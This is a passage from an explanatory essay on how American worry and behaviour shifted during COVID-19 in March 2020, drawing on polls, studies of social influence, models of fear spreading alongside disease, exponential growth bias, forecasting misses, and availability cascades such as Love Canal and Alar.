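The polling on behaviour from this week is harder to interpret, because people had less and less choice about what they did. When KFF (2020) polled again from 11 to 15 March, 42% of adults had changed or cancelled travel plans, up from 13% in February, and 40% had cancelled plans to attend a large gathering. Among those who answered from 13 March onwards, the figure for gatherings was 49%, but 63% of parents in this group said that their child's school or daycare had closed. Older people and those with serious health conditions were no more likely than others to report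 taking precautions, although they faced the greatest danger.

### After 16 March: behaviour keeps changing while worry levels off

Gallup asked about the same precautions in three surveys, two in mid-March and one over the following weekend. The columns below show the results in that order.

| Avoided because of the virus | 13–15 March | 16–19 March | Following weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with large crowds | 59% | 79% | 92% |
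| Public places such as stores or restaurants | 30% | 54% | 72% |
| Small gatherings of family or friends | 23% | 46% | 68% |

The share of people avoiding small gatherings tripled in about a week. People stopped going to large events first, then to shops and restaurants, and stopped seeing family and friends last. Most people started with the precautions that disrupted ordinary life least and took the more disruptive ones later.

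The change was widespread but uneven. Between the first two surveys, the share of people avoiding small gatherings rose from 12% to 37% among Republicans and from 32% to 52% among Democrats. It rose from 30% to 60% in the most densely populated fifth of the country and from 18% to 33% in the least densely populated fifth. The Northeast had the largest rise of any region, from 20% to 56%.

Gallup asked people whether they had taken each precaution, were considering it or had not considered it. The answers can show when people start a precaution, but not when they stop, and they don't distinguish someone who skipped one dinner party from someone who has seen nobody for a week. Gallup addressed this in its 16 to 19 March survey by also asking about contact with people outside the household in the past 24 hours. Just over half (53%) reported very little contact or none, close to the 54% who said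 they were avoiding public places.

People may also exaggerate how careful they are, especially once officials have asked them to stay at home. The phone location data from the District of Columbia don't have this problem, and they also show a rapid change in behaviour. However, they can't be used to confirm the exact percentages in the polls.

Worry rose much less over the same days. In Gallup's web survey, the share of adults who were worried rose from 62% in mid-March to between 70% and 73% from 20 March, and was 74% by the start of April. Worry had almost levelled off within about a week, with roughly a quarter of adults still not worried.

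It is less clear whether people became more intensely worried. In Gallup's polls, 26% were "very worried" both in early March and at the start of April, so the whole increase was in people who were "somewhat worried". But FOX 2 Detroit reports that in polls by the Associated Press and NORC, the share who were extremely or very worried rose from 31% in mid-March to half in the next poll. The pollsters offered different answer options, and Gallup asked about exposure rather than infection. Pew's results are closer to those of the Associated Press and NORC. Courthouse News (2020) reports that 66% saw COVID-19 as a major threat to public health when Pew asked between 19 and 24 March, compared with 47% across its whole earlier survey.

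Beliefs about infection and death also changed at different times, so the date when concern seems to stop growing depends on which belief is measured. Garfin and colleagues surveyed 6,514 people in three consecutive groups between 18 March and 18 April. The perceived chance of catching the virus stayed at about 22% throughout, so by this measure the rise had ended before the survey began. But the perceived chance of dying if infected, which had not risen in the mid-March surveys, went from 13.7% in the first group to 19.8% in the third. People also reported more social distancing in each successive group.

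### How sudden was each change, and which came first?

Dividing each rise by the time between surveys gives a rough measure of its speed. The times below run from the middle of one survey period to the middle of the next.

| Measure | Change | Time | Average rise per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about exposure (Gallup) | 36% to 60% | About 27 days | 0.9 points |
| Named COVID-19 as the most important problem (Gallup) | 13% to 45% | About a month | 1 point |
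| Saw a major threat to the nation's health (Pew) | 42% to 55% | 4 to 5 days | 3 points |
| Avoided stores or restaurants (Gallup) | 30% to 72% | About 7 days | 6 points |
| Avoided small gatherings (Gallup) | 23% to 68% | About 7 days | 6 points |

By this measure, avoiding shops and friends spread about seven times as fast as worry, but the comparison may understate how quickly worry rose. Pollsters measured behaviour every few days in the second half of March, but worry only twice in the preceding month and a half, and an average over a long gap between polls hides any sudden rise. If all 24 points of the first rise in worry came in the week after the CDC's warning, worry grew by more than 3 points a day that week, about as fast as the perceived threat in Pew's survey.

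Online search data is daily, so the timing of searches is clearer. They peaked by 12 March, about 20 days after they had stopped falling. At that point, most people had not yet started avoiding restaurants or small gatherings.

The order in which the measures changed is more certain than how fast they changed. Gallup's measure of worry rose 38 points in total, 24 of them before the middle of March. Most of the people who gave up restaurants and small gatherings did so after that. Mild worry therefore spread first, then searches peaked, and then everyday behaviour changed the most.

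Travel fits this order less well. The polling firm Langer Research (2020) compares KFF's figures with a later poll by ABC News and the *Washington Post*. The share who had cancelled travel rose from 13% in mid-February to 42% in mid-March and 53% by 25 March, so most of the increase came no later than the main rise in worry. A holiday is easier to give up than seeing friends, and some people no longer had a choice once the European travel ban began.

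Even the levels depend heavily on how the question is worded. In polls from roughly the same days in mid-March, 49% of Americans told KFF they had cancelled plans to attend large gatherings, while 59% told Gallup they had avoided events with large crowds. Joining figures from different pollsters into one curve could produce a ten-point jump that never happened. Each speed in the table comes from answers to the same question, or nearly the same one, which avoids this error.

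The samples have limits too. Pew recruits its panel from random addresses and lends tablets to people without internet access, so it doesn't depend on volunteers the way Wise and colleagues' sample does. In March, 81% of the panel members it invited answered, but the response rate is only 4.5% when Pew also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights its results to match the population by age, race, education, party and other characteristics. If people who join panels follow the news more closely than others, weighting can't correct for that, and the public might look more concerned than it was. This would distort estimates of how much concern changed over a few days less than estimates of how concerned people were, provided that similar people answered throughout.

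Priority is the hardest measure to place in the sequence. Few people named COVID-19 as the country's most important problem in early March, when 60% were already worried about exposure, so priority rose later than mild worry. The share who named it in April almost equalled the 46% who had named terrorism a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gallup asks the question only about once a month, so its polls can't show whether priority jumped in the same week as behaviour or rose gradually until April.

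## Did concern about COVID-19 spread from person to person, or did everyone react to the same news?

Most Americans who gave up restaurants in March 2020 did so within days of their friends. They may have influenced each other, but they were also following the same news, and people tend to have friends who resemble them. Timing alone can't show which of these explains the pattern. The best studies therefore use an event that affected a person's friends but not the person, such as an outbreak in a distant city where the friends live, and test whether the person's behaviour changed too.

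### Why similar reactions do not prove influence

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the reflection problem. Because a person and their mirror image move together, someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell which one was causing the other to move. Similarly, a researcher who sees only how a group behaves can't tell whether the group's average behavior influences its members or reflects what they would have done anyway.

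A simple equation shows why. Suppose each person's caution has two sources, the news and other people's caution:

caution = *cn* + *bm*.

Here *n* is how alarming the news is, *m* is the average caution in the population, and *c* and *b* are the strengths of the two effects. If everyone is alike, the average *m* must also equal *cn* + *bm*, which gives

*m* = *cn*/(1 − *b*).

Average caution is 2*n* both when *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 and when *c* = 2 and *b* = 0. Influence accounts for half of the caution in the first population and none in the second, but polls would give identical results. When *b* is below 1, it equals the share of the total reaction that comes from influence. If *b* is 1 or more, each round of reactions is at least as large as the one before, and caution keeps growing until something outside the equation stops it. This is the condition for a tipping point in the earlier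 models.

Records of who is friends with whom don't by themselves show whether concern spread from person to person. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) give the example of Ian, who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Ian may be following Joey's example, but they may have become friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unmeasured trait affects both people's friendships and their behaviour, data on who knew whom and who acted when can't reveal how much influence there was, unless researchers make strong further assumptions.

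*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both are injured, and whose weight then changes because of their injuries. Similarly, two friends who met through an asthma clinic might both have stayed at home early in March 2020 because of their asthma, without either persuading the other.

One proposed test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey's behaviour should predict Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found this asymmetry. It can arise when people named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them.

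### Friends in badly hit places

Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Social Networks Shape Beliefs and Behavior*, used data on Facebook users who had agreed to share their location, about 7.2 million in a typical week. They counted a user as staying at home if the user's phone stayed all day within one map square about 600 metres wide. For each user, they also calculated the average number of COVID-19 cases by 15 March in the counties where the user's friends lived.

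They then compared people in the same zip code, who faced the same local outbreak and rules. In February, those with more friends in badly hit places stayed at home as often as their neighbours, on 17 to 20% of days. By early April, the half of each zip code with more such friends stayed at home on nearly 35% of days, compared with just under 32% for the other half.

People with friends in New York or Seattle may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as being more liberal. Bailey and colleagues addressed this by following the outbreak as it moved. In March, people with friends in the early hotspots increased their time at home the most. By June the worst new outbreaks were in states like Texas, Oklahoma and Arizona, and people with friends there increased their time at home the most. A fixed trait such as political outlook can't easily explain why different people reacted in different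 months. The pattern held in every month from March to July except April, when the effect was not statistically significant.

Other details suggest that friends mattered. The effect was about as large at weekends as on weekdays, so the ability to work from home does not explain it. Cases near a person's 25 closest friends had almost three times the effect of cases near the next 25. Cases near friends more than 100 miles away had nearly as much effect as cases near friends who lived nearby, so people were not just cancelling visits to friends. But the effect was close to zero in the poorest third of zip codes, and it was strongest among adults under 35.

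People's opinions shifted too. Those whose friends lived near twice as many cases devoted a roughly 10% larger share of their public posts to the virus and were about 7.5% less likely to join a Facebook group that campaigned to reopen the economy. Since experts' warnings were already widespread, Bailey and colleagues think that friends mostly repeated facts people had already heard, and that those facts had more effect coming from a friend.

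*Social Connections with COVID-19-Affected Areas Increase Compliance with Mobility Restrictions* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Pursiainen, 2020) found a similar pattern across American counties. It compared them by how many Facebook ties their residents had to China and Italy, the first countries with major outbreaks. In counties with one standard deviation more of these ties, compliance with restrictions on movement was nearly 50% higher than average. This evidence is weaker because it compares whole counties, and a county with many ties to Italy may also have more travellers, more early infections and more people who read foreign news.

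Both studies measure the effect of having friends in dangerous places. This is a form of social influence, but it need not produce a cascade. If a woman in Ohio stays home because her brother in New York describes the ambulances outside, there is no cascade unless her caution then affects other people. In the equation above, her brother's account is part of *n*, the news that reaches her, and is not evidence of how large *b* is.

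### Did people copy what their friends did?

To estimate *b*, researchers need a change in friends' behaviour whose cause doesn't affect the person directly. In *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used the weather, because rain keeps people at home. If it rains in one county, and people in a dry county who have many friends there also go out less, their friends' behaviour is a plausible reason.

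The study covered 2,502 American counties from 1 March to 18 April 2020. It used the weather and shifts in visits to different kinds of business to predict how much people's friends in other counties moved around. People visited 5.6% fewer places when their friends visited 3.0% fewer, and 2.4% fewer people left home when 1.5% fewer of their friends did.

These effects are surprisingly large, corresponding to a *b* of 1.6 to 1.9, well above the level at which a small change feeds on itself. Taken literally, they would put the United States past a tipping point in March 2020. But in the Facebook data, the share of people staying at home rose from about 18% to just over 30% and then levelled off. Either influence weakened as more people stayed in, or the estimates are too high. They could be too high because rain in one county often comes with rain in the next. Holtz and colleagues adjusted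 for local weather, but they acknowledge that their method relies on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

They also studied stay-at-home orders. Without accounting for effects between places, they found that a county's own order reduced the share of phones leaving home by 3.2%. When all the states with social and travel ties to a given state issued orders, the share of phones leaving home in that state fell by 9.1%. They estimated that orders in about a third of those states had as much effect as the state's own order. People may have been responding to their friends in other states, or to the news, since an order in New York was reported nationally.

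Because American states influence each other, it is also hard to know which moved first, as Tian, Caballero and Kovak (2022) point out in *Social learning along international migrant networks*. They studied Mexico instead, where the outbreak came about two weeks later than in the United States. Records of identity cards issued to Mexicans living abroad show which American counties the emigrants from each Mexican municipality live in. American counties are unlikely to have followed Mexican municipalities, so any influence probably ran from the United States to Mexico.

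People in Mexico reduced their movement more if emigrants from their area lived in American counties where people stayed at home more. When distancing in those counties was one standard deviation higher, movement in the Mexican area fell by about half a standard deviation more. The result hardly changed when Tian and colleagues adjusted for COVID-19 cases in both places, government orders and the money migrants sent home. Because they adjusted for American cases, the effect seems to come from what people in those counties did, and not only from how bad their outbreaks were.

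This is the clearest evidence that precautions can spread along personal ties. It does not show how much of the total change in Mexico came through those ties, because a comparison between municipalities leaves out anything that affected all of them equally. The people studied also had relatives in a country with a worse outbreak, and most Americans in March 2020 had no similar source of early warning.

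### Shared news

Bento and colleagues found that searches showed no trend in the days before a state announced its first confirmed case, then rose abruptly, as expected if people were reacting to the same news. Searches for "coronavirus symptoms" rose by 52%, more than searches for "coronavirus", and searches for "hand sanitizer" rose by 35%. Searches about quarantine, school closures and face masks did not rise immediately, so people mostly looked for basic facts.

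Bento and colleagues compared each state with others on the same date, which removes the effect of any national event and so underestimates the effect of news as a whole. The 36% rise in searches for "coronavirus" is only what a local case added to the national trend. When the extra searches disappeared within two weeks, the state had returned to the pattern of the other states, where interest could still be growing. *Public Attention and Policy Responses to COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aksoy, Ganslmeier and Poutvaara, 2020) found a similar link across countries, where the share of searches about COVID-19 depended strongly on whether there were cases.

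States that announced their first case later had larger and faster responses, as threshold models would predict for a population closer to its tipping point. But by then the disease was also killing more people elsewhere, which gave everyone better reason to look it up.

The most famous shocks came within about an hour on the evening of 11 March: the European travel ban, Tom Hanks's positive test and the suspension of the basketball season. Hanks's test may have affected people in a way that official warnings did not. If people give more weight to information from those they identify with, as Bailey and colleagues suggest, a well-liked actor may influence them somewhat as a friend would. The suspension showed a large business giving up money to avoid the virus, and millions of fans knew that other fans had heard the news too.

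The announcements came so close together that national data can't show how much each one contributed. Comparing fans with other people would not fully solve this, because the news reached almost everyone and fans may differ in other ways.

That evening's events can explain only part of the change, because searches and worry had been rising before it and most of the people who gave up shops and restaurants did so days later. The announcements could have started the move away from shops and restaurants, but people who heard them on Wednesday and were still eating out at the weekend must have needed something more to make them stop.

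### Fear or the law?

Some of the change in behaviour could have come from government orders rather than concern. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone records of visits to businesses to estimate how much. Neighbouring counties and cities often issued orders at different times, even within one commuting area. Two similar hair salons a few miles apart might therefore face different rules on the same day, while their customers saw the same news and lived near the same outbreak.

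Total customer visits fell by more than 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only about 7 of those points. Visits had started to fall before the orders, and they fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. Customers also switched from large, busy shops to smaller, quieter ones in the same industry, which suggests that they feared infection, since an order to close gives people no reason to prefer a quiet shop.

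The remaining 53 points or so do not directly measure fear, because schools and offices closed and organisers cancelled events before many of the orders, which gave people fewer reasons to go out. The comparison could also underestimate the effect of the law. If an order on one side of a boundary also keeps people on the other side at home, as Holtz and colleagues' results suggest, both salons lose customers and the difference between them understates the order's effect. Even so, this spillover would have to be very large for legal orders to be the main cause.

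Deaths in a county probably affected behaviour partly through local news and partly because people knew someone who was ill. But Ciancio and colleagues found that perceived infection risk had no clear link to local case numbers in mid-March. People may have judged the overall danger from national news, but decided whether to go shopping based on what was happening nearby.

### Trusted voices and separate jumps

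Even viewers of the same network heard different accounts of the danger. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) studied the two most popular cable news shows in the United States, both on Fox News. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the virus from early February. Sean Hannity at first dismissed the danger, then gradually changed his position from late February.

Carlson's and Hannity's shows had politically similar audiences, so comparing their viewers is a better test than comparing Fox viewers with everyone else. Carlson's viewers changed their behaviour earlier than other Fox viewers, and Hannity's changed theirs later. Bursztyn and colleagues also found more cases and deaths in areas where people watched more of Hannity's show relative to Carlson's. To check that this didn't just reflect who chose each show, they used local habits about when people watch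 television. These habits affect which show people see but have no obvious connection to the virus.

Viewers could have checked either host's claims against ordinary news reports. An experiment in *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) suggests why many did not. People across the political spectrum chose opinion shows over straight news even when the researchers offered them large rewards for learning objective facts.

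Party differences were even wider. In *Polarization and Public Health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) showed with smartphone location data that people in areas with more Republicans reduced their movement less, even after adjusting for local policies, population density and cases. In their survey, Republicans also saw less risk to themselves and expected a less severe pandemic. Gallup's polls had shown no such gap in early February.

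Social influence can widen a partisan gap like this. Charoenwong and colleagues found that counties with more social ties to places with a high Trump vote complied less with restrictions, so friends could delay caution as well as encourage it. Shalizi and Thomas show that when people copy friends who share a trait, the trait can predict behaviour even if it has no effect of its own. Some of the difference between Republicans and Democrats could therefore have come from small early differences that spread within each group.

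When groups judge the same news differently, concern can jump several times instead of once. In the earlier worked example, with peer influence of *J* = 6, concern jumped from 21% to 96% when the net evidence *h* reached −2.58. Suppose a country has two equally large groups whose members influence only each other. The second group trusts the news less, so its *h* is always 1.0 lower. When concern in the first group jumps, only 3% of the second group is concerned, and national concern rises from about 12% to 50%. Concern in the second group jumps only after the evidence strengthens by another 1.0. If pollsters reported only the national figure, and each jump took a week or two, the two jumps could look like one gradual climb.

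The groups must be quite separate for this to happen. If a sixth of the influence on each person comes from the other group, the first group's jump pushes the second almost to its tipping point, and the evidence has to strengthen by only about 0.1 more before the second group jumps too. In Gallup's polls, Republicans remained far less worried than Democrats for weeks. If strong peer influence caused the changes, either very little of it crossed party lines or the two parties started with very different views of the evidence.

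If Republicans strongly influenced each other, the share who were worried should have passed quickly through the middle levels, but it was still 64% in early April. Perhaps worry jumped at different times in many smaller circles of Republicans. A simpler possibility is that each person responded separately to Hannity, Trump and the rising death toll, and there were no jumps at all.

### When fear and disease spread together

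In an epidemic, people's reactions change the danger itself, because the virus spreads more slowly if frightened people stay at home. The threshold models leave this effect out. *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease* (Epstein, Parker and colleagues, 2008) presents a model in which fear and disease both spread by contact. A person can catch fear from someone who is ill or from someone who is only frightened. Frightened people may withdraw from public life, which slows the disease. If they lose their fear and return while others are still infectious, a second wave can follow.

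In this model, fear can spread ahead of the disease because people who aren't sick can pass it on. This would fit the finding that Americans far from the early outbreaks rated their own risk of catching the virus as high as New Yorkers rated theirs, though television could have had the same effect.

In *The spread of awareness and its impact on epidemic outbreaks*, Funk, Gilad and colleagues (2009) modelled awareness as information that loses quality each time one person passes it to another. In their model, someone who hears of an outbreak directly from a patient takes more care than someone who hears of it fourth-hand. If everyone mixes at random, awareness makes an outbreak smaller but can't prevent it. If information and disease spread through the same local contacts, awareness near the first cases can sometimes stop the outbreak.

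*Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) compared a related model with American data from 2020. In many states, deaths rose quickly, then plateaued or fell more slowly than they had risen. The model reproduced this pattern by assuming that people take more precautions when more people are dying. It did not assume that fear spreads from person to person, so the fit is not evidence that fear spread that way.

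The model also made an error relevant to hysteresis. It predicted that people would go out more only after deaths began to fall, but in most places movement started to increase before deaths first peaked. Weitz and colleagues could account for this by adding fatigue, meaning people gradually tire of precautions even while the danger remains.

### How much of the March shift can each explanation carry?

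Legal orders explain roughly a ninth of the fall in visits to businesses, or somewhat more if people also responded to orders elsewhere. They can't explain the rise in worry in late February and early March, because the orders came later.

The growing danger and shared news together probably explain the timing. People across the country reacted within the same few weeks, and in the Facebook data much of the change was common to everyone. Even the half of each zip code whose friends were less exposed went from staying at home on 17 to 20% of days to almost 32%. Having more friends in badly hit places added only about three percentage points. Separating the effect of the danger from that of the news is harder, since most people knew of the danger only through the news. The effects of county deaths on shopping suggest that the danger itself mattered, and the gap between Carlson's and Hannity's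 audiences shows that how the news presented it mattered too.

People did influence each other, and the Mexican study is the most convincing evidence of it. The total effect of this influence could be much larger than the three-point difference between neighbours. If everyone's friends became more cautious in the same week, everyone felt some of the same pressure, and comparing neighbours can't reveal it. This shared pressure is the part of *b* that can't be measured because of the reflection problem. If the estimates from the weather experiment are right, influence was the main cause, but they are too large to accept without confirmation. Most plausibly, national news of a fast-growing danger started the shift, and people's responses to each other then enlarged it by an unknown amount.

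None of these studies shows a true tipping point with hysteresis. That would require comparing concern at the same level of danger before and after the jump, and the danger did not return to its February level that spring. The United States had fewer than 5,000 known cases on 16 March and more than 2 million by 12 June.

The decline in staying at home is, if anything, evidence against hysteresis. The share of Facebook users staying at home fell steadily in May, though never below 20%, while the virus was far more widespread than when they had first stayed in. Visits to businesses also recovered when governments lifted their orders. Chicago Booth, the business school where Goolsbee and Syverson work, reports that activity fell by 8% when orders began and rose by 5% when they ended, a difference that could be due to chance. Strong hysteresis in shopping would have kept most of those customers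 at home. But this comparison tests only the small part of the fall that the orders caused, and people may have gone out again because they were tired of staying in or needed to earn money, even if they were still afraid.

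## How well does public concern track the actual danger?

In early February 2020, Americans were about as worried about COVID-19 as they had been about SARS in 2003. SARS killed nobody in the United States, while COVID-19 went on to kill more than a million people there. Public concern can be too low while a danger grows, or too high when the danger is small.

### Underestimating fast growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. It appears when people extend a series of numbers or picture duckweed spreading over a pond, and it persists when researchers pay for accurate answers.

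*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of the bias among Americans, conducted in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of American cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. The true curve was getting steeper, but the average guesses formed almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants had a rough idea of the outbreak's size but misjudged how fast it was growing.

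Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, but they did not test where participants got their beliefs.

This kind of error could help explain both the calm and the jump. In the epidemic in the earlier table, cases double every three days. Suppose someone always expects the next six days to add as many cases as the last six. On day 6 there are 400 cases, and this person expects 700 by day 12, but the true figure is 1,600. On day 12 they expect 2,800 by day 18, but the count reaches 6,400. Their forecast is 44% of the true figure each time, but the shortfall grows from 900 cases to 3,600, so growth at a steady rate surprises them more each time.

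In the second study, half the participants first read a short note explaining that many people wrongly assume cases grow at a steady pace, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the true curve than the other group's, and they supported social distancing more.

In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. By then, cases would have doubled five times, a 32-fold increase. One group estimated only the final number. The other first estimated the number at four points along the way, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and it gave more support to distancing and a lockdown. Both groups knew the doubling time, so the first group must have miscalculated what it implied. An official who announces only a doubling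 time may therefore leave many listeners expecting far too few cases.

The evidence that people misjudged the growth is stronger than the evidence that correcting them changed their views on policy. If the corrections had done nothing, differences in support this large would still have appeared about 2% of the time. The studies also took place after concern had jumped, so they can't show that the bias kept people calm in February.

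People can also be cautious without understanding exponential growth. *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, a German study, found that 39% of the students surveyed strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth. But in two of three imagined scenarios, at least 80% of the students called it unacceptable to ignore social distancing.

### Who saw COVID-19 coming?

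People with more practice at prediction also missed it. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, collects predictions from "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reports that on 20 February they gave only a 3% chance that there would be 200,000 or more cases a month later. The count passed 200,000. Metaculus, a site where anyone can post forecasts, did passably on questions about the virus, though not as well as enthusiasts for pooled forecasts might have hoped.

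This miss counts against the superforecasters. If a rival had put the chance at 30% rather than 3%, the outcome would favour the rival by ten to one. But one miss does not prove that the superforecasters were careless, since events with a 3% chance should happen three times in a hundred.

Investors were slow too. American share prices reached a record on 12 February, three weeks after China had locked down Wuhan. They fell sharply on 24 February, a day before the CDC's warning and about three weeks before most Americans stopped going to restaurants. Alexander dates the real plunge to mid-March, which makes investors look slower than they were.

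Many journalists told readers not to worry. A Vox tweet denied that the virus would become a deadly pandemic, and a Daily Beast article complained that the virus was dominating the headlines when it had killed no Americans and flu was the real threat. President Trump also emphasized how few Americans were infected. The new virus had killed fewer people than flu in January, but comparing their current totals was misleading because only the new virus was growing exponentially.

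Some people warned about COVID-19 early. In February, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that Americans had a civic duty to prepare. Alexander also passes on a list of people who got it right on Twitter, including Bill Gates, the investor Balaji Srinivasan and the economist Robin Hanson. Several others on the list, such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning under uncertainty. Alexander, who was also part of it, began half-hearted preparations in mid-February and in early March advised readers to prepare.

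### Was the mistake in the forecast or in the response?

Alexander argues that predicting the pandemic was hard and that the real failure was waiting for certainty. On 6 February the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and she urged people to stock up on food and other essentials. People who followed her advice were prepared even though her forecast was wrong.

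Alexander illustrates the difference with a survey about cryonics, which means freezing people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them one day. Regular users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for the procedure, put its chance of working at 12%. A comparison group with no interest in it said 15%. The first group thought a 12% chance of a second life was worth the price, while the second apparently treated a 15% chance as meaning it wouldn't work. Similarly, an UnHerd article notes that people refuse to play Russian roulette even though they have an 83% chance of being fine.

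The rule behind this argument is that a precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *L* is the loss that the precaution would prevent if the disaster came, and *C* is what the precaution costs. The break-even probability is therefore *C*/*L*.

American officials reasoned this way in 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one of them died. President Ford set aside $135 million to buy enough vaccine for the whole population, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent a loss that large, it was worth paying for as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5%. If it could prevent only half the loss, the break-even chance was about 7%.

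The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and the programme led to some deaths. This calculation leaves out those deaths and the option of waiting. A member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

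Alexander says that a 10 or 20% chance of averting catastrophe would have justified quarantine and social distancing against COVID-19. That may be right, but these measures cost far more than a cupboard of tinned food, so their break-even probability is higher, and he does not estimate it.

His case is stronger against officials who took a lack of proof that something was true as proof that it was false. He notes that the CDC had advised the public against masks for years, through several outbreaks, because few good trials showed that they worked. He thinks an 80% chance that they worked should have been enough to recommend them, since people only had to wear a cloth over their faces. McGlade and van den Hove, in *Ecosystems and managing the dynamics of change*, describe a similar case in fishing. When cod stocks collapsed in the 1980s, Norway halted fishing and paid for research, while senior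 Canadian officials said there was no proof that fishing on spawning grounds did harm. Three years later the Norwegian stock was at its largest in 25 years, and the Canadian stock was still in trouble. Sea temperatures and food supply also affect cod, so the halt in fishing may not explain the whole difference.

### Had the early worriers cried wolf before?

In 2014 Tufekci warned about the Ebola epidemic in West Africa and cited a CDC projection of a million cases within months, but the final number was about 30,000. Alexander argues that such warnings may have helped contain the disease, and that Tufekci had said only that the worst might happen.

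The second defence is that a record of false alarms doesn't show poor judgement. Under the rule above, someone who rightly acts on every 10% chance of disaster will raise nine false alarms for each true one. But someone who panics about everything will have a similar record. To tell them apart, an observer would need many warnings from each, with the probabilities stated in advance, and would check whether about one in ten of the 10% warnings came true.

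Nobody seems to have compiled such a record for the people who worried about COVID-19 early. Alexander chose the people on his list after the event, because they had turned out to be right. With millions of people posting about the virus, some would have been right by luck. He suspects that the early worriers thought a pandemic was about as likely as the experts did but took that probability more seriously. However, he has no figures for what either group believed.

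### How alarm can outgrow the danger

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) combined two sets of earlier findings to explain availability cascades, in which repeating a claim makes it more believable. Psychologists had found that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they call the availability heuristic. Economists had shown how people influence each other's choices.

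In an availability cascade, influence is informational when people who know little about a risk take other people's alarm as evidence, and reputational when people who doubt the danger keep quiet or pretend to agree so as not to seem callous. The two reinforce each other, because each doubter who falls silent makes the alarm look more widely shared. Kuran described the same behavior, which he called preference falsification, in his work on revolutions, where people hide their discontent rather than their lack of alarm.

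Activists, companies and politicians can start a cascade on purpose or keep one going. Kuran and Sunstein call people who do this availability entrepreneurs, and their main example is Lois Gibbs, who lived near Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, a chemical company had filled the old canal with more than 21,000 tons of waste. It then covered the waste with soil and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were later built on or near the site.

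After heavy rain in 1976 the canal overflowed, and in 1978 local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health. Gibbs went door to door with a petition, and neighbours who had been feuding began to meet and compare the chemical readings from their homes. That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. Everyone else wanted to know why they were considered safe. The state soon agreed to move 239 families.

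Within days, some scientists said that others had overstated the danger, but new studies reported very high rates of miscarriage and other illness. In 1980 someone leaked a study that had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists later rejected the study as flawed, but by then the *New York Times* had put it on the front page. Residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up old waste sites, at a cost of $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

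In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that 6,000 samples of soil, air and water showed no evidence of contamination. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody had shown that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk. Alexander's argument can be used to defend the residents, since nobody knew in 1978 whether living beside thousands of tons of chemical waste was safe. Moving a few hundred families may have been sensible at the time, whatever later tests found. But this doesn't justify the years of spending after the results came in.

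The second case is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked officials whether it was safe to pour apple juice down the drain. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States.

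The EPA first estimated the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. The later estimate means 4 cancers per million exposed children instead of 238. A United Nations panel thought even this was too high, but Kuran and Sunstein also cite two scientists who still maintained in 1998 that the warnings had a solid basis.

Kuran and Sunstein do not count it as a cascade when many people react independently to the same event. Love Canal therefore fits their definition better than Alar does, because residents visibly persuaded each other. A huge audience heard about Alar from one broadcast, and many parents may have thrown out their apples without consulting anyone. However, the group behind the Alar report planned for people to hear the message repeatedly from different outlets, which fits the idea of availability. Kuran and Sunstein have no data on who influenced whom, so the cases illustrate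 their theory but don't test it.

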